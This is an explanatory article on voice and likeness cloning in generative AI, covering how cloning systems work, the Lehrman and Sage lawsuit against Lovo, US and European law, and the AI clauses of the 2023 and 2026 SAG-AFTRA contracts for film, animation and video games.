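# Collective governance of personal likeness and voice in generative AI

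## How voices and faces enter generative models

Generative AI models can produce speech, singing, photographs and video of people. Some of this output is a digital replica, a computer-generated voice or image that is recognisable as a particular real person. A voice clone is a digital replica of a voice, and can speak or sing words the person never recorded. Other output resembles no particular person, although the model that produced it had to be trained on recordings of many people. Actors, singers and language communities have sought a say over both kinds of use. Some have acted alone through contracts and lawsuits, and others have acted together through unions, votes and shared licences.

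Recordings that Paul Lehrman, a New York voice-over actor, made in 2020 show where in the process a person could have a say in how their voice is used. Lehrman and a second actor, Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voice-overs. According to their lawsuit, an anonymous user who worked for Lovo hired Lehrman through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, to read some scripts. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would be used only for one research project, and the employee gave it in writing. Lovo paid him $1,200 for 104 recordings. In July 2023, the lawsuit says, he heard a podcast narrator who sounded exactly like him, and Lovo was selling the voice to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow". In *Opinion and Order*, the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) presumed this account true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before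 trial. Lovo maintained that its use was "fully permissioned".

The recordings went through three stages. Capture means making or collecting a recording, and Lehrman agreed to it on conditions. Training means adjusting a model's parameters using recordings. The actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen LLP, allege in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025) that Lovo trained on the files twice, once for its general model, Genny, and once for a separate neural network for Kyle Snow. They allege that nobody asked Lehrman about either use. Output is what the finished model produces, in this case speech from any sentence a Lovo customer typed. According to the same brief, Kyle Snow was the platform's default voice from 2021 to September 2023. Lehrman had no way to turn down a job done with the clone.

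Lehrman knew that someone was buying his recordings, but other people may not know that their voices or faces have been captured. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) covers lawsuits accusing nine technology companies of collecting users' recordings without consent to train their models.

### How voice cloning works

A voice-cloning system is a text-to-speech model with an extra input that specifies whose voice to use. The input comes from a speaker encoder, a neural network that converts an audio clip of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers called the speaker embedding. The list has 192 numbers in ZONOS3-Mini (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*). Engineers train the encoder so that two clips of one speaker give similar lists and clips of different speakers give dissimilar ones. They usually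 measure the similarity of two lists a and b by cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

The speech model then uses the embedding in every prediction it makes. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) gives a typical layout. The embedding comes first in the sequence, followed by the text to be spoken and a boundary marker. The model then adds speech tokens one at a time, each standing for a short slice of sound. It estimates p(yₜ | e, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token yₜ given the speaker embedding e, the text x and the speech so far. A decoder turns the tokens into a waveform. ZONOS3-Mini needs only 15 frames of ten codes each for a second of speech.

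A system can copy a person's voice without having trained on it. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) explains why, using an open system called YourTTS. During training, an encoder turns each utterance into an embedding, a set of numbers representing the speaker's voice, and the speech model adjusts until its output fits the embedding. After enough speakers, the relation between numbers and voices also holds for people outside the training data. The system needs a clip of a new person only when it generates speech in their voice. Keeping every recording out of every training set therefore does not protect an actor from being cloned by anyone with a short clip.

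Companies call this method instant or zero-shot cloning. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains that the clip guides the model without changing it, so a voice cloned from calm narration may sound different when the text calls for strong emotion. Unusual voices and accents also come out worse if the model was trained on few like them.

A developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on recordings of one person. This changes the model's parameters and produces a clone that works better across styles of speech. Fine-tuning used to require long studio sessions, and ElevenLabs, a company that sells both kinds of clone, still advises between half an hour and three hours of audio. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Turkish that needs much less audio. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to an unchanged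 model, on one to five minutes of speech, which took about two minutes on a single chip. Across four speakers, the fine-tuned clones' average similarity to a held-out recording of the real person was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for instant clones.

| System | Method | Audio of the person |
|---|---|---|
| ZONOS3-Mini, Clark and colleagues | Conditioning on a clip | 1–60 seconds (clips used in training) |
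| Alania-2, Saygili and colleagues | Conditioning on a clip | 3–30 seconds accepted, 20–30 recommended |
| Instant clone, ElevenLabs | Conditioning on a clip | 10 seconds minimum, 1–2 minutes advised |
| Alania-2, Saygili and colleagues | Fine-tuning an adapter | 1–5 minutes |
| Professional clone, ElevenLabs | Fine-tuning | 30–180 minutes |

*A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025) reports that Tortoise TTS, another open system, can clone a voice from 3 to 10 seconds of audio. More audio does not always help. Alania-2's instant clones improved with samples of up to about 30 seconds, then got much worse, with nearly half the characters wrong at 60 seconds. A voicemail greeting is long enough for several of these systems, and a working actor's published reel is long enough for most.

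Cloned voices score close to the original on automated measures of similarity. Clark and colleagues used software to score their clones against the reference clip on a scale from 0 to 100, then scored a second, genuine recording of the same speaker for comparison. On clean read speech, the clone scored 83.4 and the genuine recording 70.7. On noisier clips from everyday settings, the clone scored 77.3 and the genuine recording 79.3. They had tuned the model partly on the same scorer, though it had already reached 83.1 on clean speech before that tuning. These software scores do not show that a friend would be fooled, but they suggest that the encoder loses little of what distinguishes one speaker from another.

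ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, and its developers have published it for anyone to download. Nobody is in a position to ask a person running a downloaded model at home whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. A company that runs cloning as an online service can ask customers for proof of consent. Saygili and colleagues require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before they will fine-tune on a voice, but for instant clones they rely on the customer's own statement that the speaker agreed.

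Faces enter image and video models by the same two routes. Either a face encoder converts a photograph into an embedding that conditions the generator, or someone fine-tunes the generator on a few pictures of one person. Voice and image generation are also merging into single systems. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) starts with a model that generates video with its soundtrack. After the addition of one layer and a fairly short round of further training, the model could generate speech in the voice of a reference clip. On a test with 30 speakers, it matched the voices more closely than five dedicated speech systems did.

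### Replicas, and models that resemble nobody

A voice can be cloned from a clip of one person, but the model that does the cloning must be trained on an enormous amount of speech from other people. Its general ability comes from all of them. Clark and colleagues trained their model on 6.1 million hours from public and private collections. Lovo advertised that it had built Genny with "1000s of voices". Listeners would not recognise any of those speakers in such a model's output unless a user had asked for that speaker's voice.

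A developer can also use the model to make voices that belong to no one. Saygili and colleagues did this for the two voices built into the October 2026 release of Alania-2, which they designed by computer and chose in a blind comparison of twelve candidates. Real speech made up only a tenth of the training data. It came from YouTube videos under Creative Commons terms, and sorting software grouped it into nearly 20,000 speakers. A larger model, VoxCPM2, generated the other nine-tenths, so the people in VoxCPM2's own training data also contributed indirectly to Alania-2, though none of them can identify any sentence of its output as their own voice.

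Lehrman and Sage complained that colleagues recognised clones of their voices and, separately, that their recordings had helped improve Genny for every voice on the platform. A right that depends on recognition can help with the clones but is of little use against the use of recordings to improve Genny. Existing law makes much the same distinction.

### What existing law covers

Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it, and Oetken's ruling treated each stage differently as a result. He let Sage's claim proceed where Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors. He dismissed the claims over the clones' output, because the US Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, however good the imitation. He also dismissed the claim over training, but allowed the actors to refile it, since their complaint had not explained what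 training is. The actors then argued that training converts recordings into spectrograms, pictures of sound energy over time, and duplicates them hundreds of thousands of times. Lovo answered that this was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Copyright therefore covers the copying of captured recordings, may cover training, and does not cover output unless a clone reproduces the recording itself. It belongs to the recording's owner, who in commercial work is often the client.

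The right of publicity, which many US states recognise, gives people control over the commercial use of their name, image or voice. New York's version requires written consent for use in advertising or trade. Lovo argued that the statute covered only digital replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, and held that selling a voice under an invented name did not take it outside the statute. Because the right protects a recognisable person against public use, it does not cover capture and has little application to training. Its application to output is also uncertain. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, reads New York's law as more or less confined to advertising and doubts that it covers the sale of the cloned voice as a product. Other states' laws differ, and Congress has yet to pass the federal right described in Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces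 the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Courts are meanwhile hearing claims about likenesses less direct than Kyle Snow. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge refused in October 2026 to dismiss a suit by the former NPR host David Greene over a voice in Google's NotebookLM. Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse the music generator Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

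Performers' rights are a separate body of law, established internationally by the Rome Convention of 1961 and well developed in Europe, though the United States has only a narrow equivalent for live music. They give actors, singers and musicians, but not people who aren't performers, a say over who may record a performance and who may copy the recording. They are strongest at capture. They can extend to training where it involves copying a recorded performance, but performers commonly sign these rights over to the producer as part of the job. They don't cover output, because a clone reading a new script doesn't copy a performance that took place. A Danish bill would close that gap for realistic imitations of an artist's performance (Lombardo, 2026, *A new sense of self*).

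Data protection law covers the widest range of people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether it is a recording of an ordinary phone call or a film role. It governs making such recordings and training on them, and Lombardo thinks it may also apply to a replica clear enough to identify someone. It does not cover output in a voice that identifies nobody. Where the regulation applies, people cannot always veto the use of their data, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing it, and a company can try to rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead.

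### Why people act in groups

Lehrman did most of what a careful person could do alone. Before delivering anything, he asked twice what the recordings were for and got the answers in writing. Oetken found those messages enough to support a claim for breach of contract, but they did not prevent the clone. A buyer who wants thousands of voices can do without any one of them, so a single actor has little power to demand inspection rights, a penalty clause or a share of later income for a job that pays $1,200, as Lehrman's did, or $400, as Sage's did.

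He also could not see what happened to the files, and he found out about the clone by chance three years later. When the actors complained, Lovo replied that Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, its name for Sage's clone, were unpopular and had negligible sales. According to the actors' brief, however, Kyle Snow was the default voice and was promoted as the platform's fourth best. An outsider cannot verify either account. This lack of access also weakened the actors' case in court. Oetken acknowledged that it is hard to plead details about a company's closed software, but still dismissed the first training claim because it lacked them.

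Going to court costs far more than either actor earned from Lovo, and winning may bring in little money. Lehrman and Sage sued in May 2024. Two years later, a few weeks before a hearing on the training claim, Lovo filed for bankruptcy and the judge paused the case. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) put the company's estimated assets at $245,224. The actors had tried to sue on behalf of every voice actor whose voice Lovo had used without permission or proper pay. A class action would have spread the cost, but it brings people together only after their voices have been used.

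Other arrangements bring people together earlier, so that a company has to deal with them as a group when their voices or faces are recorded or before training begins. A union agreement, or collective agreement, is a contract between a union and employers that sets minimum terms for everyone working under it. In a data trust, a steward manages many people's data rights and owes them a duty of loyalty. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that shares control of money or assets through votes and rules recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

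## The Hollywood actors' contract

Film and television actors in the United States bargain over digital replicas through the Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA), which had about 160,000 members in 2023. The union negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. Their film and television agreement gives an actor with two lines the same consent clause as the star, though the star may negotiate better terms.

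A replica reproduces a particular person, and under the agreement a producer needs that person's permission to use it. A synthetic is not recognisable as anyone, so the producer has no individual to ask and has to deal with the union instead.

### The 2023 strike and its terms

SAG-AFTRA members were on strike from 14 July until 9 November 2023. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studios have always been reluctant to agree to contract language on technology with no established record of use, and the resulting impasse over AI helped cause the strike. Members ratified the new contract on 5 December by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

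The contract distinguishes two kinds of replica for principal performers (the cast other than background actors). SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, defines an employment-based digital replica as one created in connection with the performer's job on a particular film or show, for example by scanning them on set. It remains employment-based even if the producer later wants to use it in a different film. An independently created digital replica is not made in connection with a particular job, and it is used in a film or show on which the performer is not otherwise working. An actor might own such a replica and license it to producers. Both definitions cover voice clones as well as replicas of faces.

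A producer who wants to scan an actor must get the actor's consent and give 48 hours' notice, or notice at the time of hiring if the job starts sooner. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, for instance in bold type, and the actor must sign or initial it separately. The producer then needs consent to use the replica, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the use, and must ask again for a new project or a different use. The makers of a series can get consent for several episodes at once, but only by naming each episode and describing what the replica will do in it. After an actor's death, the decision passes to their authorised representative, or to the union if the producer cannot find one.

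Some members worried that the word "reasonably" would let producers give vague descriptions. The union answered that an arbitrator, the neutral person who rules on disputes under the contract, would read the phrase as requiring a specific description. Under the Hollywood contract, the producer has to volunteer the kind of information Paul Lehrman had to ask for, and the union can pursue a complaint on the actor's behalf.

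An actor may still find it hard to refuse a scan. The union told members that a producer can decline to hire someone who will not be scanned, as producers could before the contract. The difference is that the actor now learns about the scan before taking the job. The producer also owns the replica, but the union negotiated a consent requirement that limits what the producer may do with it. For independently created replicas, this requirement has exceptions where the First Amendment protects the use, such as satire, criticism or a docudrama.

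Producers pay for an employment-based replica based on the number of days the performer would have worked to play the same scenes in person. They also owe any residuals the performer would have earned by doing the work, which are further payments made when a film or show is released in a new market. The 2023 contract left the price of an independently created replica to negotiation.

Background actors did less well. One member complained that they seemed to be paid for the day of the scan but not for the use of the replica, even in scenes that take several days to shoot. The union did not dispute this, but replied that a producer may not use a replica to avoid hiring a background actor or to get around the number of background jobs the contract covers on each production.

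SAG-AFTRA brought these terms to later talks over its video game contract, which led to another strike. The British actors' union Equity modelled an agreement on the same terms.

### The 2026 changes to replicas

The two sides negotiated a successor contract between 9 February and 2 May 2026, with a six-week break, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes its AI clauses, many of which close gaps in the 2023 terms.

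One gap concerned replicas made without a scan. A producer can now build a replica from footage shot for the film, without the actor's participation or knowledge. In 2023 the union had described employment-based replicas as those made with the performer's participation and independently created replicas as those made without it. A producer could have used that distinction to argue that a replica built from footage was independently created, which would have made the price negotiable and let the producer use the exceptions for satire and docudrama. The union had already taken a broader view of employment-based replicas in a 2024 bulletin, and the new contract settles the matter by classifying any replica made from a performer's work on a picture as employment-based, whether or not the performer was scanned.

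Producers may use a replica to alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received on or before the last day they performed the scene. Suppose an actor films a scene in which her character refuses a bribe, and the writers later decide that the character should take it. Under the old wording, the producer could have used the rewritten script to justify making the change with her replica, but the change now requires her consent.

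The contract sets the first minimum price for independently created replicas. Producers must pay at least the union's day rate for using one, and they owe residuals if a human actor would have earned them for the same performance. This matters most to actors with little bargaining power, because a well-known actor could already ask for more than the minimum.

The new contract requires producers to get an actor's consent before using a replica to make the actor speak another language. Since 2023 they had been able to do this without asking, and the union explained at the time that its agreements already permitted dubbing. The requirement applies only to pictures that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027, so a film shot in the contract's first year can still be dubbed this way without the actor's consent. The clause gives no say to the actors abroad who would otherwise have recorded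 the foreign-language version.

During a strike, producers may not use a performer's replica if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. In 2024 the union said that replicas would count among the services its members withheld, but it conceded that a producer who had obtained consent before a strike could keep using the replica within the limits of that consent. The new clause appears to remove that exception, because it applies regardless of when the performer consented. Without such a rule, studios could have collected consents in the months before a contract expired and kept filming during a strike.

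The 2023 contract had no terms on storing replicas after the scan. Producers must now restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised use or copying. That standard lets producers take cost into account, and a producer could meet it and still suffer a leak.

If a producer sells a replica, it remains responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's financial standing and the buyer agrees in writing to the same obligations, including arbitration. The union must reply within 21 days and may not unreasonably withhold approval. The union had previously told members that a buyer would need their consent for any future use, but warned that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. Keeping the original studio liable gives an actor a solvent company to pursue if the replica ends up with one that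 goes bankrupt, as Lovo did.

A producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, meaning a reason it could state. This discourages producers from scanning a whole cast in case the scans prove useful later. The producer does not have to disclose the reason automatically when it hires the performer, so an actor who wants to know it will probably have to ask. Asking carries some risk because the producer can still hire somebody else.

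Other clauses cover narrower cases. Producers may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except for security, such as a fingerprint lock on set. They may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. They may use audition recordings, including the "self-tapes" that actors film at home, only for casting. The agents list this last clause separately from the AI terms, but it is also relevant to cloning, because a self-tape is long enough to clone a voice from and actors send them out for many jobs they do not get.

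### A scene that replaces three days of work

An example shows the effect on pay. Suppose a producer has scanned an actor on set with her consent. After filming ends, the director wants another sequence, which would have taken her three days to perform. The producer describes the sequence to her and asks to make it with her replica. If she refuses, the producer has to bring her back or leave the sequence out.

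If she agrees, the producer multiplies the days by her daily pay. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists a minimum of $1,283 for a day performer from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027, so the minimum for the sequence is 3 × $1,283 = $3,849, plus residuals. The rate rises by 3% a year, so the same three days will cost at least $4,206 plus residuals in the contract's final year.

The minimum may be lower if the actor did not work on the film and licenses her own replica to the producer. The agents' summary gives the day rate as the minimum payment for using an independently created replica, with no mention of counting days. The table assumes that the minimum applies once.

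| How the producer makes the sequence | Minimum payment, July 2026 to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Films the actor for three days | $3,849 |
| Uses a replica made during her employment | $3,849 |
| Uses a replica made independently | $1,283 |
| Uses a synthetic | No fixed sum; the producer bargains with the union |

A producer who replaces an actor with an employment-based replica saves nothing on the actor's wages but may save on the set, the crew and the schedule. The actor is free to take another job on those days. The weak point is the number of days, which the producer has to estimate and nobody can verify because the performance never took place. If the producer estimates two days for the same sequence, the actor loses $1,283 and would have to dispute the estimate.

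### Synthetics and the test of "significant additional value"

A synthetic performer threatens actors differently from a digital replica because the producer has no actor to pay. The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain with it before using a synthetic performer, but did not require them to justify the choice.

A figure meets the definition only if generative AI creates it, the producer has hired no human for the role, and it is meant to give, and gives, the clear impression of a human performer. It must also not be recognisable as any particular person or have a human voice actor. A generated body with an actor's voice therefore falls outside the definition, though the voice work remains a union job. If a generated face resembles a known actor, the rules for replicas apply. Under a rule the union negotiated in 2023, a producer who wants to give a generated figure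 a specific performer's eyes, nose, ears or mouth has to bargain with that performer.

In the 2026 contract, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also say they intend to keep synthetics out of any "human role" that a person would otherwise play, unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the picture. Although this is only a statement of intention, the union may take a violation to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

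Insiders told TheWrap that the contract does not define "significant additional value". It does require a synthetic to add that value over a digital replica as well as over an actor in person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, said the union wanted the comparison with replicas because producers often justify synthetics by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, even a stunt performer. He argued that a replica can do almost anything a synthetic can, including fall off a building, so danger is no reason to use a synthetic. Using a replica also means that a union member has consented and is owed payment.

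If replicas and synthetics have nearly the same abilities, the main advantage of a synthetic is that it needs neither consent nor wages. Disputes may therefore depend largely on whether an arbitrator accepts a lower budget as "value" to the picture. The stated preference for human performance suggests that saving wages should not count. A producer of a low-budget film might reply that the picture would not be made without the savings.

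The union had been expected to ask for a simpler rule, under which a producer using a synthetic would pay a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it, because synthetics were still hypothetical for them. For the three-day role in the example above, the payment would have been $3,849 at the minimum rate, which is unlikely to deter a studio. The agreed procedure may be more expensive. Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and possible arbitration to take about a month, during which the producer has to plan locations, sound stages and other actors' schedules without knowing the outcome. He described that uncertainty as a deterrent in itself. However, the payment would have been automatic, whereas the union has to win an arbitration before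 it can collect damages.

#### Tilly Norwood

The "Tilly tax" is named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character from the London studio Particle6. The character's rise in 2025 made synthetics contentious in Hollywood in the months before the contract talks. In July 2026, a month after members ratified the contract, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in a feature film, *Misaligned*. According to Pierrepont's *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (2026), the union replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character generated by a program trained on performers' work without permission or payment. It also warned producers who had signed its contract that they would have to give notice and bargain if they used a synthetic. Eline van der Velden, who runs Particle6, presents the film as proof that AI has a place in premium filmmaking and is more than a cheap substitute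 for people. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, she says the character creates work for Hollywood's creative workers and does not take actors' jobs.

*Misaligned* would be an awkward first test of the rule. The contract binds only the producers who sign it, so the rule would apply only if a signatory makes the film. Norwood's character is also an AI being with "no real body" and "no childhood". Crabtree-Ireland has said that one justification producers offer is that the character is synthetic. A producer could argue that such a part is not a "human role". The union could answer that human actors have played robots since the first films about them, and that a human would otherwise have played this part.

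As of early December 2026, five months after the new rule took effect, there appear to be no public reports of a producer giving notice under it or of an arbitration over it. Nobody yet knows how an arbitrator will read "significant additional value", or whether the threat of arbitration has led producers to drop plans for synthetics.

### Licences to train AI models

The union's complaint about Norwood was partly about training, which the rule on synthetics does not address. A producer could comply with that rule while using a synthetic from a model trained on thousands of union performances without the performers' consent.

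The 2023 contract did not mention training. When members asked why the union had not banned it, SAG-AFTRA answered that it could not have won a ban in that round of negotiations and that no other Hollywood guild had won one. It added that the courts were still deciding whether training required consent, and that it had kept its right to argue that training on members' work was prohibited.

The 2026 contract has a clause on training, but a narrow one. It applies when a producer licenses performances to an outside company for training and meets all of these conditions:

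- The company receiving the licence is not affiliated with the producer.
- The licence provides for the producer to be paid.
- The licence covers performances in pictures or soundtracks made under the union's film and television agreements.
- The purpose is to train a generative AI system that is publicly facing and commercially available.

When a producer "grants" a licence, it must notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. Because the duty begins when the licence is granted, the discussion may well come after the deal is done. Neither the union nor the performers can veto the licence, and the clause gives the performers no share of the payment.

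A studio that sold an AI company the right to train a public video generator on its films would have to tell the union. It could train a model for its own use on the same films, or let a sister company do so, without telling the union. The clause also has no effect on a developer that copies films from the internet without a licence.

The union gains information, which Lehrman lacked in his case against Lovo. It would learn from a notice that a licence existed, and might learn at the meeting what the studio earned from it. The union could use this information to seek a share of the earnings in the next round of bargaining, although confidentiality terms might prevent it from informing the actors whose performances were sold. Individual consent to training would be harder to arrange than consent to a replica, because a film library contains the work of thousands of performers and a studio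 could not easily remove one of them from every scene.

### The vote and the case for a ban

Members ratified the 2026 contract on 4 June with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Approval was higher than in 2023, but turnout was about half as high. Roughly 18% of eligible members voted for the new contract, compared with 30% for the 2023 contract, while the share voting against fell even more steeply, from about 8% to less than 2%. Dalton (2026) wrote in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that the result was widely expected and that a walkout never seemed likely. The low turnout is therefore not surprising and is weak evidence of either enthusiasm or discontent.

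Some actors regard anything short of an outright ban on synthetics as a failure by the union, according to Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, a digest of a news report. The far-left World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) condemned both the actors' and writers' contracts as a betrayal by union officials.

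The case for a ban rests partly on how much the rule leaves to judgement. A producer can argue for using a synthetic performer, and an arbitrator who has never seen such a case will decide whether the argument is good enough. A ban would avoid these disputes. The contract's length strengthens the objection, because the union may have to wait until 2030 to tighten the rule if it proves too loose. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) recounts that the studios proposed a term of four years instead of the usual three, and that the union agreed after the studios had made it worthwhile for members.

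Union leaders reply that the test and the threat of arbitration will confine synthetics to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News. SAG-AFTRA had already explained why it did not seek a general ban on AI in 2023. US labour law requires employers to bargain over some subjects, chiefly wages, hours and working conditions, but lets them decline to discuss others. AI involves both kinds of subject, and the boundary is unclear. The union also pointed out that a ban would not bind companies outside the contract, so it could have unintended consequences. Particle6 illustrates the concern. If only the studios that employ union actors had to give up synthetics, companies that employ none could still use them and would have lower costs.

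That argument also applies to the rule the union did accept, since a company outside the contract doesn't have to give notice or bargain either. The union supports federal legislation on replicas partly for this reason. One practical advantage of the rule over a ban is that the studios agreed to it without a strike. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the rule would let the two sides work through real projects as they arise and write something more concrete next time.

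### The animation contracts

Actors who voice cartoons work under separate agreements. Members ratified new contracts for television and basic cable animation on 29 October 2026, with about 94.5% in favour, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. Both contracts also run until 30 June 2030. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the television agreement adopts the live-action contract's AI improvements and keeps provisions designed for animation performers. The union won its first AI protections specifically for voice actors in the previous animation contract, in 2024.

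Animation needs some terms of its own because the live-action definition of a synthetic depends on whether a figure gives the clear impression of a human performer. A cartoon fox with a generated voice would not look human, but it could replace a voice actor.

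## Video game voice actors and the union's deals with AI companies

As in animation, video game audiences often hear or watch performers they could not name. One actor may voice several minor characters or provide a monster's growls. A motion-capture performer wears sensors so that the studio can transfer their movements to an animated figure, and never appears on screen. Protection that depends on recognising a person therefore helps these performers less than it helps a film star.

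It is also harder to estimate how much work a replica replaces in a game than in a film. A film producer can estimate the days an actor would have needed, but what game characters say and do depends on the player. Developers have long recorded words and phrases separately and had the game join them into sentences during play. In a chart explaining its proposals to members, SAG-AFTRA (2025) compared this to making a quilt from pre-recorded pieces. The union accepted the employers' point that nearly all movement during play works similarly, with the player's button presses triggering recorded actions. Reusing recordings was therefore normal in games long before generative AI, and a general rule against it would have been unworkable.

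Stitched dialogue limits a character to lines that can be assembled from recorded pieces, while a voice clone can speak any line. If the clone is connected to a language model, it can answer whatever a player says for as long as people play the game.

### The strike of 2024 and 2025

SAG-AFTRA's main contract for games, the Interactive Media Agreement, covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts. Negotiations over a new version began in October 2022, and the union called a strike starting 26 July 2024, according to Slator's *Screen Actors Guild’s New Game Localization Contract Limits AI Use for Dubbing*. The union said that the two sides had settled many issues, but that employers would not "plainly affirm, in clear and enforceable language" that the AI terms would protect all performers under the contract. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the negotiating committee, called AI "the centerpiece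 of our proposal package" in an interview carried by TRT World.

Developers could still hire union actors during the strike if they signed an interim or independent agreement that included AI protections. Lightspeed LA was the first to agree to these, in September 2024, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *SAG-AFTRA announces agreement with AI voice company Ethovox*. By April 2025, SAG-AFTRA had signed more than 195 games to these agreements. The agreements kept some members working and showed that many developers could accept the union's terms, though smaller studios had less reason than a large publisher to hold out for the right to reuse performances across a long series of games.

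Members could not work for studios without an agreement, or promote games they had already appeared in. These restrictions affected the development of several games, according to VGC's *Union actors could appear in early game demos, under new SAG-AFTRA plan* (2026).

The union suspended the strike once it had a tentative deal. On 9 July 2025 members ratified the contract with 95.04% in favour (Graphic Policy, *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement*, 2025). Minimum pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with further rises of 3% each November from 2025 to 2027, for a compounded increase of about 26%. The contract runs until 31 October 2028.

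### What the games contract requires

Like the film contract, the games contract distinguishes between replicas made mainly from work done under the contract and independently created replicas, which a studio might make from a podcast interview or by typing the performer's name into a generative AI tool. The rules on independently created replicas protect only performers who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, according to *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a guide for producers by the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The union had included that limit in its counterproposal of 2 May 2025, which appears in TheWrap's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025).

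Both kinds of replica must be "objectively identifiable" as the performer. In a May 2025 proposal published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), the employers accepted that this could include the performer's voice "in the role of a character", and the final terms kept the idea. An actor can therefore have protection for a famous character even if nobody knows the actor's everyday voice. The contract does not define the test further. Davis+Gilbert read it as excluding any performance that players could not identify as the actor's, even if the studio made it with AI and the actor's likeness. This would be a serious gap for people who play minor characters, though the union might dispute the reading.

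#### Consent

A studio needs the performer's written consent to create or use a replica, in a separate document or a rider that the performer signs. As in Hollywood, the studio must give a "reasonably specific description" of the use. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* lists what the performer must learn:

- the genre of the game and the size of the role
- whether the game draws on existing published material, and whether the performer would be returning to an earlier role
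- whether the content is sexual or violent, or includes slurs
- whether the replica will generate speech live during play

For most uses, a studio cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires a performer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a commentary on the contract's full text, points out that this protects performers from pressure to sign away broad rights before they start the job. A performer's consent normally remains valid after death.

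A studio may use a replica without the performer's consent in pre-production material for a series in which it has already engaged the performer, provided it does not release the result to the public. It may also adjust recordings without consent using established tools, for example to reduce noise or change pitch. The First Amendment exceptions for independently created replicas are much the same as in the film contract. A studio also does not have to ask the performer directly if it gets such a replica from a third party the performer has authorised, such as a licensing platform.

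In November 2026 SAG-AFTRA introduced another agreement that gives developers an alternative to generated voices in early work. It lets them hire union actors for demos before a publisher has funded the game, but developers who crowdfund cannot use it.

#### Pay and usage reports

The contract bases pay for replicas on the amount of dialogue or on a multiple of scale, the union's minimum pay. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* gives the multiple for live dialogue.

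| Use | Minimum payment |
|---|---|
| Dialogue generated before release, with a replica made mainly from work under the contract | A set rate based on the number of lines, at about ten words a line |
| Dialogue generated before release, with an independently created replica | None; the studio and the performer or licensor negotiate |
| Dialogue generated live during play, with either kind of replica | 7.5 times scale |
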